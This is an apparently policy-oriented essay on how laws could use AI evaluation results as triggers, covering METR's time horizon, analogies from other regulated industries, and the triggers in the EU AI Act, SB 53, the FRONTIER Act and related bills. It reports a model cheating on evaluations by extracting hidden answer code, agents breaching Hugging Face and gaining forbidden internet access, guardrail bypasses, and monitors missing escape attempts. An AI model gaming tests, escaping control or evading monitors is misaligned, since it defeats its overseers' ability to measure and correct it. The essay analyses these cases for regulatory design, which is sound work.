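METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much AI models can do on their own, and a regulator might want to build a threshold on it. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

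P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for ten hours. METR's agents usually finish much faster than people do.

The choice of 50% matters to a regulator. If b were 1 and the 50% horizon were 10 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 2.5 hours, 99% of the time on tasks of about 6 minutes, and 1% of the time on tasks of 990 hours. A hospital that depended on the model would care about the 99% horizon, while an attacker who can retry many times might be satisfied with the 1% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

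METR has the opposite problem with the best models, which succeed on nearly all its tasks. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took an expert eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably, and most of the 14 were hacking puzzles or machine-learning tasks, which companies train their models to do anyway.

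GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness. METR's evaluation found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

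| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, the model would have been below it by the standard method and far above it by the others, and even the standard method couldn't rule out a horizon over 24 hours.

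None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the regulator wants to know whether a model can do research as instructed. But finding a way into a hidden file takes skill, and that skill matters a great deal if the fear is that a model will get around its controls. The sensible course is to publish the horizon with cheating counted as failure, and to report cheating separately with its own threshold. The law would also have to specify the wording of the instructions, since METR believes it affects how often a model cheats.

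Because the main measurement had failed, METR relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, put the model below even the lower "High" threshold. These judgements may have been sound, but they rested on the surrounding evidence, and a law that named only the main measurement would have provided no way to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold.

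### Does the horizon hold in real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam tested whether METR's time horizon applies to real tasks, using figures that companies have published about their own research. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale, which he derived from the models' general ability scores, were 33 and 41 times as long.

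The direction of this gap is believable, but its size is not well established. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and the long horizons in his comparison are extrapolations. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own researchers know their work and may finish up to ten times faster. The gap also depends on the required success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If the required rate were about 50%, the real horizon would therefore be a few hours, many times longer than 16 minutes.

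OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, so one number can't describe both. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. In one of them, models designed new evals, and METR's staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threshold for automated research that relied on self-contained programming tasks could therefore produce a false alarm about a model that still lacks the judgement to direct research.

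### How other industries deal with rare disasters

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of a meltdown without waiting for one to happen. They draw a fault tree, which breaks an accident down into combinations of smaller failures, and use the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators that have been in service for decades. If each of two pumps fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in every 10,000 times.

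The American nuclear regulator uses such calculations to check plants against a goal of less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, that is one case in about 2,900 reactor-years. The count mixes many designs and countries, so it doesn't refute the figure calculated for any particular plant. But it gives reason to doubt the assumption that failures are independent, because at Fukushima one tsunami disabled many of the backup generators together. Similarly, in 1989 debris from one engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines jet.

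This method applies to the barriers around AI models, but not to the models themselves, which have no separate parts with known failure rates. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 1% of attempted escapes. If their misses are independent, both systems miss one attempt in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as using the same AI model, both miss about one attempt in 900. Developers can measure these rates by staging escapes, and a regulator could ask what the barriers have in common.

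Aviation also shows how to regulate a risk when nobody can measure its rate. To demonstrate by testing alone that software fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Aviation authorities instead require more rigorous development and checking of software whose failure would be more serious. An AI regulator could do the same where a 3,000-run test is impossible, though good procedures are weaker evidence of safety when nobody wrote the software line by line.

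Since 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve treatments on the basis of animal studies when the decisive human experiment would be unethical, such as exposing volunteers to anthrax to see whether a treatment saves them. For approval, scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the treatment prevents it. The treatment should normally improve survival, or another outcome that clearly matters to people, in more than one species. The company must also study how the treatment works in patients if an attack ever makes that possible.

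These conditions would suit tests for biological weapons or self-replication fairly well. A regulator could accept a proxy test if its designers can explain how the ability leads to the harm, if different kinds of proxy agree, if the proxy is close to the harmful act, and if the developer commits to checking the result against real incidents. The comparison is imperfect because biologists knew a lot about how animals differ from people before the rule existed, while nobody knows as much about how a simulated network differs from a real one, or a harmless virus from a dangerous one.

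Bank regulators describe a severe recession, banks estimate their losses in it, and a bank passes if it would still have enough capital. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published results for Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank. Its core capital was projected to be 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets in the recession scenario, more than twice the 5% needed to pass. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue Dexia and break it up. In July 2010, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland had both passed an earlier European test, and by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

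Dexia depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and lenders who lost confidence in it stopped renewing their loans. The regulators had mainly tested whether banks could absorb losses, not whether they could survive a sudden shortage of cash. This was a gap in the tests' content validity, and accurate calculations couldn't make up for it. Bank regulators could at least learn from the failure, and they later required large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Testing every company against the same scenarios is worth copying because it lets a regulator compare them, but an AI developer that passes has shown only that it can cope with the dangers the test's designers thought to include.

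### What regulators can check in the meantime

Some assumptions about precursors can be tested against the records of past models, which should show whether the precursor came before the dangerous ability and how much warning it gave. Hacking has so far followed the expected order, from expert-level puzzles in 2025 to a simulated company network in April 2026 and the hardened Zero Energy network by December. Anyone who treated the April result as a precursor would have had up to eight months to prepare. In biology, good scores on questions came before any clear success with novices in a laboratory, but nobody knows how long the gap will last.

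Near misses provide evidence without a disaster. The American nuclear regulator reviews mishaps at working plants, calculates how likely each one was to lead to core damage, and records the event as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. AI regulators don't have the failure rates for such a calculation, but they could still record which barriers an agent got past and which one stopped it. If repeated incidents were stopped only by the same last barrier, or by luck, that would be a stronger reason to act than the number of incidents.

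Agreement between independent tests can also raise confidence if the tests have different weaknesses. AISI and METR found similar doubling times for the length of tasks that models can do, but both measure difficulty by human working time and use tasks that a computer can mark, so both results could be wrong for the same reason. Combining a simulated attack, a trial with human attackers and the forensic record of real break-ins would be better.

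People who grade results should agree with one another too. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for any score that decides whether a company may deploy a model or has complied with a rule. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement beyond chance. The loss-of-control review by Uuk and colleagues reported two such measures, but its raters scored below 0.80 on both.

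Testers can also make predictions and score them later. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so if the event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and an 80% forecast scores 0.04. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no track records to judge, but a few results now exist. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee considered their January 2026 forecasts about software engineering much too conservative a month after making them. In the laboratory trial with novices, by contrast, most forecasters expected AI to help more than it did.

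These few cases suggest that people underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how soon the scores will matter in practice. A regulator could test whether this pattern is real by requiring each developer to forecast three things before releasing a model: how soon an open model will match it, how often outsiders will get past its refusals, and how many confirmed break-ins will involve it. These forecasts could all be checked within a year, and developers with poor records could then face a wider buffer. A good record on ordinary break-ins would be some reason to trust a developer's forecast about an attack on a power grid, but very little reason to trust its forecast about extinction.

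## What triggers do existing laws and bills use?

A regulator can order new tests of a repaired model only if a law grants that power and states what triggers it. Legislators in Europe and several American states have passed laws on the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed more. None of these laws or bills appears to name a test and a score that triggers a legal duty. Test results have legal force only indirectly, through thresholds that companies set for themselves or through an official's judgement.

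The European Union's AI Act has applied to the developers of such models since August 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in spring 2026. The main proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the American AI Security Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, the AEGIS Act.

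Most of these use several triggers, each for a different duty or power:

| Trigger | Rules that use it | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | Basic duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing information about a model |
| Company revenue or spending | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Heavier duties, such as a published safety framework or a working shutdown system |
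| Designation by officials | EU AI Act, American AI Security Act, AI Incident Reporting Act | Risk assessment, government review or incident reporting |
| Capability threshold written by the company | EU code of practice, SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | The safeguards that the company has promised |
| Incident | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act, AI Incident Reporting Act | A report to the government |
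| Actual or predicted catastrophe | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, AEGIS Act | An order to restrict or halt a model |

### Computation as a first filter

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

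California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later training of the same model towards the total. New York uses the same figure. The threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is apparently meant to be the same, but the printed text gives it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations and would make almost any foundation model a frontier model.

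Developers can estimate the computation before training starts. For a standard language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. An invented model with a trillion such weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be well above the European line and just below the American one.

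A compute threshold is attractive mainly because the number is available early, an inspector can check it against the developer's hardware records, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. A regulator also needs a way to decide which models warrant an expensive evaluation without first evaluating them all.

The amount of computation used to train a model becomes less informative about its abilities as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that this requirement halves every year. After three years it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold but still above Europe's. After four years it would be below both.

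None of these thresholds counts the computation used when a model is run. A model can often do more if it is allowed to work for longer, as the tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggested. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore present different dangers if one developer lets its customers use much more computation on each task. Specialised biological models could also be dangerous at a size far below either threshold.

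Legislators can deal with some of this by letting an agency change the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. California's technology department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would help if ordinary models grew past the thresholds, but if better methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

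### Regulating the company instead of the model

A rule can also apply to a company because of its size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company that spends heavily on AI research is likely to produce the most capable models whichever method works best, so a trigger based on spending still works when training methods change. Such a rule also covers what the company does between releases. That matters for loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

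Existing rules mostly combine the two approaches. In California, a developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations has the heavier duties only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The FRONTIER Act adds up three years of revenue and AI spending:

| Category | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
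| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said that tying coverage to research spending would limit the bill to a "handful of companies" and spare smaller ones, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

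A company has to meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter a higher category. A laboratory that spent $9 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore have only the lightest duties. It would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the government about the risks of using its models internally. People worried about automated AI research might want to watch exactly this kind of laboratory. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap without affecting most start-ups, since few of them spend $1 billion.

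The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness because it relies partly on training cost, and the cost of a given amount of computation falls as chips improve. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

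Supporters of the FRONTIER Act accept that its numbers will go out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that a later Congress could replace them without changing the rest of the system, because outside experts would make the technical decisions. This is a fair defence of using size to decide whom to examine, but it depends on the experts having a usable standard for what counts as dangerous.

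### Where test results enter the law

Of the statutes in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to using an eval result as a trigger. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The criteria include the model's size, number of users, level of autonomy, and benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. A high score could therefore support a designation, but the Act doesn't set a score that requires one.

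The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it has powers to restrict or withdraw a model. A test result can therefore lead to a legal order, but the Act leaves officials to decide how bad the result must be. This lets them adopt new tests when old ones stop being useful, but gives developers little warning of which results would lead to an order.

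Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice. The code asks each developer to define its own tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. This resembles the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, but a regulator can question the developer's choices.

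SB 53 also leaves the thresholds to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, so a threshold it sets for itself can have legal consequences. When OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September 2026, California law already required the company to follow the framework in which it had defined that level.

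The law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own threshold, but the company can still write a vague or very high one, and can change it later if it publishes a justification. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties.

The FRONTIER Act copies the duty to write and follow a framework. It would also require a licensed outside verifier to assess whether very large developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

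That definition depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate reliably. It could also permit a very large danger. Suppose a verifier expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thought it might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 5%. A verifier who put the benefits at $500 billion could accept a chance of almost 50%, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same test results.

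Each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department would approve or reject them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article defending the bill's June draft, says the reason for licensing private verifiers is that "the tests don't exist yet." If so, it would be premature to write one into the statute. The bill doesn't itself require a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The company must state within 14 days what it has done or will do about them, and the verifier must then give an opinion on whether that is enough.

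Two narrower bills rely more directly on capability. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department consult companies and researchers, develop capability thresholds, and designate the models that meet them, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers of those models would have seven days to report dangerous activity, including the discovery of abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or of evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. Developers could therefore have to report such an ability within seven days of an eval revealing it, even if nothing had gone wrong.

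### A review with a 30-day clock

The American AI Security Act would require a government test before covered AI models are released. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September 2026 and introduced it with Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

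The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy.

An official definition and a planned release therefore trigger the review, and the evaluation comes afterwards. Its result could still determine whether the model is restricted, so testing has more force under this bill than under any of the state laws. But the bill, as described here, doesn't state a level of capability at which the NSA must recommend restrictions.

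The time limit is more practical for some evals than for others. GPT-6 Astra usually broke into the Zero Energy network in less than two days, so the NSA could repeat that test many times within a month. The largest biology trial with novices took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, so 60 days would not be enough to repeat it for each new model. For biology, the NSA would have to use quick proxy tests or rely on trials of earlier models.

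A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but a slow test is a poor reason to release a model by default. The agency might miss the deadline because the model was unusually difficult to assess, or because a developer submitted several models at once. A law could reduce this problem by allowing release after the deadline only under temporary restrictions, for instance to vetted customers and without publishing the model's weights.

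The review also leaves out loss of control as a separate danger. An agency looking for cyber abilities might notice that a model could escape from its developer, but the review as described in the bill doesn't include assessing whether it would. Because the review comes before deployment, it might not apply to an unreleased model that a company uses only for its own research.

In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers above a compute threshold to join a Department of Energy testing programme before selling their models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both bills use an easily checked fact to decide who is tested, and leave an agency to answer the harder question of what a bad result means.

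### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act repeats this definition almost word for word, and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act uses the same two figures.

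The numbers seem to come from legislative bargaining, since they changed from bill to bill without any matching change in the evidence. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. New York's legislature first passed a bill that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving such figures from a tolerable level of risk, but nobody appears to have done so.

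The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are low compared with what most people mean by an AI catastrophe. Karnofsky looked for threats that could do $100 billion in damage, a hundred times as much. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the casualty threshold. But low thresholds have an advantage, because forecasters agree much more closely about events that kill dozens of people than about extinction.

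The definition also limits how the harm can happen. In the FRONTIER Act, the model must do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

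The damage must come from one incident, so many small frauds that together cost $1 billion would not count. The bill also excludes lost equity value, such as from a fall in share prices.

The figures in these clauses set the minimum size of harm that a company must prepare for. Extinction is covered because it exceeds that minimum, and nobody has to show that such harm is coming. The AEGIS Act instead uses figures to limit what the state may do. A court could halt a model only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Someone would therefore have to prove that harm of that size from a particular model was imminent.

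If an AI system had permanently escaped human control, far more than 50 people would be at risk, so raising the minimum casualty figure from 50 to 50,000 would change little. The dispute would be about whether the danger was imminent.

### Does the power to halt a model come too late?

The criticism of an imminence requirement is that the evidence may arrive too late for a halt to help, after the developer has published the weights or the system has spread to other computers. Waiting for an imminent catastrophe also leaves a court without the buffer that safety frameworks are supposed to include.

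A reasonable defence of the high standard is that a halt is among the most expensive things a government can do to a company and its customers, and officials may use the power badly. Lighter duties, such as testing and reporting, can apply much earlier. The break-even arithmetic partly supports this defence. If a halt costs $500 million and the threatened loss is the legal minimum of $1 billion, the halt is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than 50 percentage points. The loss would have to be more than 50% likely without the halt, and a danger of that size would probably also count as imminent.

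But if the threatened loss is $1 trillion, the same calculation requires a reduction of only 0.05 percentage points. A single standard of imminence is therefore sensible for the smallest harms in the range but far too demanding for the largest. A law could instead require less certainty as the possible harm grows, but the judge would need an upper limit on the losses considered, because the possibility of extinction could otherwise justify any order.

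The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. Because a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of harm, the Act may already cover a model that creates such a risk today, even if any deaths would come years later. This may be an accident of drafting, and a court might well reject the reading because it makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether the risk or the harm has to be close.

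The procedure under the FRONTIER Act has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
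3. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding. If the department has published methods that bear on the finding, the Secretary must first apply them in a technical assessment.
4. The final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

This is the only place where the bill connects evals to an order to stop. The connection is loose because the Secretary doesn't have to publish any methods, can issue a provisional order without an assessment, and isn't bound by a particular score. The bill could easily tighten it by requiring the department to publish its methods before an emergency.

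The order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would also apply to models that the developer later trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Violating it could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

Accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on how early the government could intervene. Tom's Hardware reports that Homeland Security could act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause" such harm, which might require only a capability rather than an actual disaster. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but a power over deployed models might not cover a similar breach during internal testing. The duty to maintain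 a working shutdown system is easier to defend, because a company can test the system in advance and it is useful whatever threshold is eventually chosen.

### Incidents that don't kill anyone

A reporting duty can take effect well before an emergency order, but only if the law covers the right incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would not have met that condition. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

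The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it caused injury, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. OpenAI discovered the breach on 19 July, so its report would have been due around 22 July. Members of the public could also report, so Hugging Face could have alerted the government when it shut the agents out on 13 July.

Because the bill doesn't define "loss of control", it is unclear whether the agent that gained forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May would have counted. A company could reasonably call that a fault in a test environment, so the bill would have to state that such near misses count.

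### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already shut down models without using any of these rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could get around the models' safety guardrails. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The office of Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wrote that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems."

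The case shows that a state can act quickly on evidence of capability and weak safeguards, without waiting for a casualty. Users have bypassed the refusals of many models, so a defeated guardrail alone doesn't explain why the department restricted these two. Their capabilities must have been part of the reason, but without a published threshold, Anthropic and its competitors couldn't know what level of capability would bring such a letter or how secure the guardrails had to be.

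Export law is also a poor fit for the danger. It restricts who receives a technology and where, but an American could do as much harm as a foreigner with a model that helps with cyberattacks. A government that can act without a published standard might also treat two similar companies differently for political reasons, and a court would have little to compare its decision against.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge an export letter sent for that reason, but the government might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival state. The clause would also conflict with the proposed Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security a separate power.

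### Where the bills stand after the midterm elections

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
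| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed by the legislature in spring |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since 23 July, while a sponsor rewrites it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House |
| AEGIS Act | Anthropic's draft |

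Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so Democrats will still need Republican support for almost any of these measures.

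The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared with the state laws. The bill would override those laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois measures among those the bill would displace. The critique also objects that the sponsors dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

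Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would override only state laws that are less strict and require more incidents to be reported. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill with her, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

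## Could voluntary or industry-run testing replace legislation?

No American law in force appears to require developers to let outsiders test a model before its release. Companies do most of the testing themselves or invite others to do it, and the federal government has mostly encouraged this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the framework is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. If voluntary testing works well enough, Congress may not need to write thresholds into law.

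### The case for leaving it to the companies

A developer knows its model better than anyone else can because it has the weights, the training records and the people who built it. It can also test the model during training, long before an outsider would normally see it. This matters most for models that are never released to the public, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

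Companies can also change their methods faster than a legislature can change a statute. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can replace a bad test in its own policy within weeks, but a statute with a bad test, such as one banning every model that beats experts on biology questions, would stay in force until the legislature amended it.

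Voluntary promises have also had effects. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build the classifiers that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments later drew on these frameworks when they wrote laws.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the policy's third version, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why a public goal helped. The classifiers needed work from many teams with other priorities, including the engineers who run the product and the staff who deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked. Once the company had published the goal, anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort, but he doubts Anthropic would have achieved it without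 something like the policy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes how good practices can spread through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that some recruits may name a safety practice to fit in, which would exaggerate its importance to recruitment.

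These are good reasons for companies to test their own models. They are weaker reasons for having no law, because a law could require testing and let an agency update the methods. Leaving it to the companies also works only if nearly all of them take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five companies has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that good safeguards cut a company's risk by nine tenths:

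| Companies with good safeguards | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| One | 4.0% |
| Four | 1.4% |
| All five | 0.5% |

If only one of the five companies is careful, the total risk falls by less than a fifth, and if only one is careless, the risk is still almost three times as high as it would be if all five were careful. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate who helped refine these policies, argues that good ones could dramatically reduce risk but that voluntary adoption can't replace regulation.

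### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

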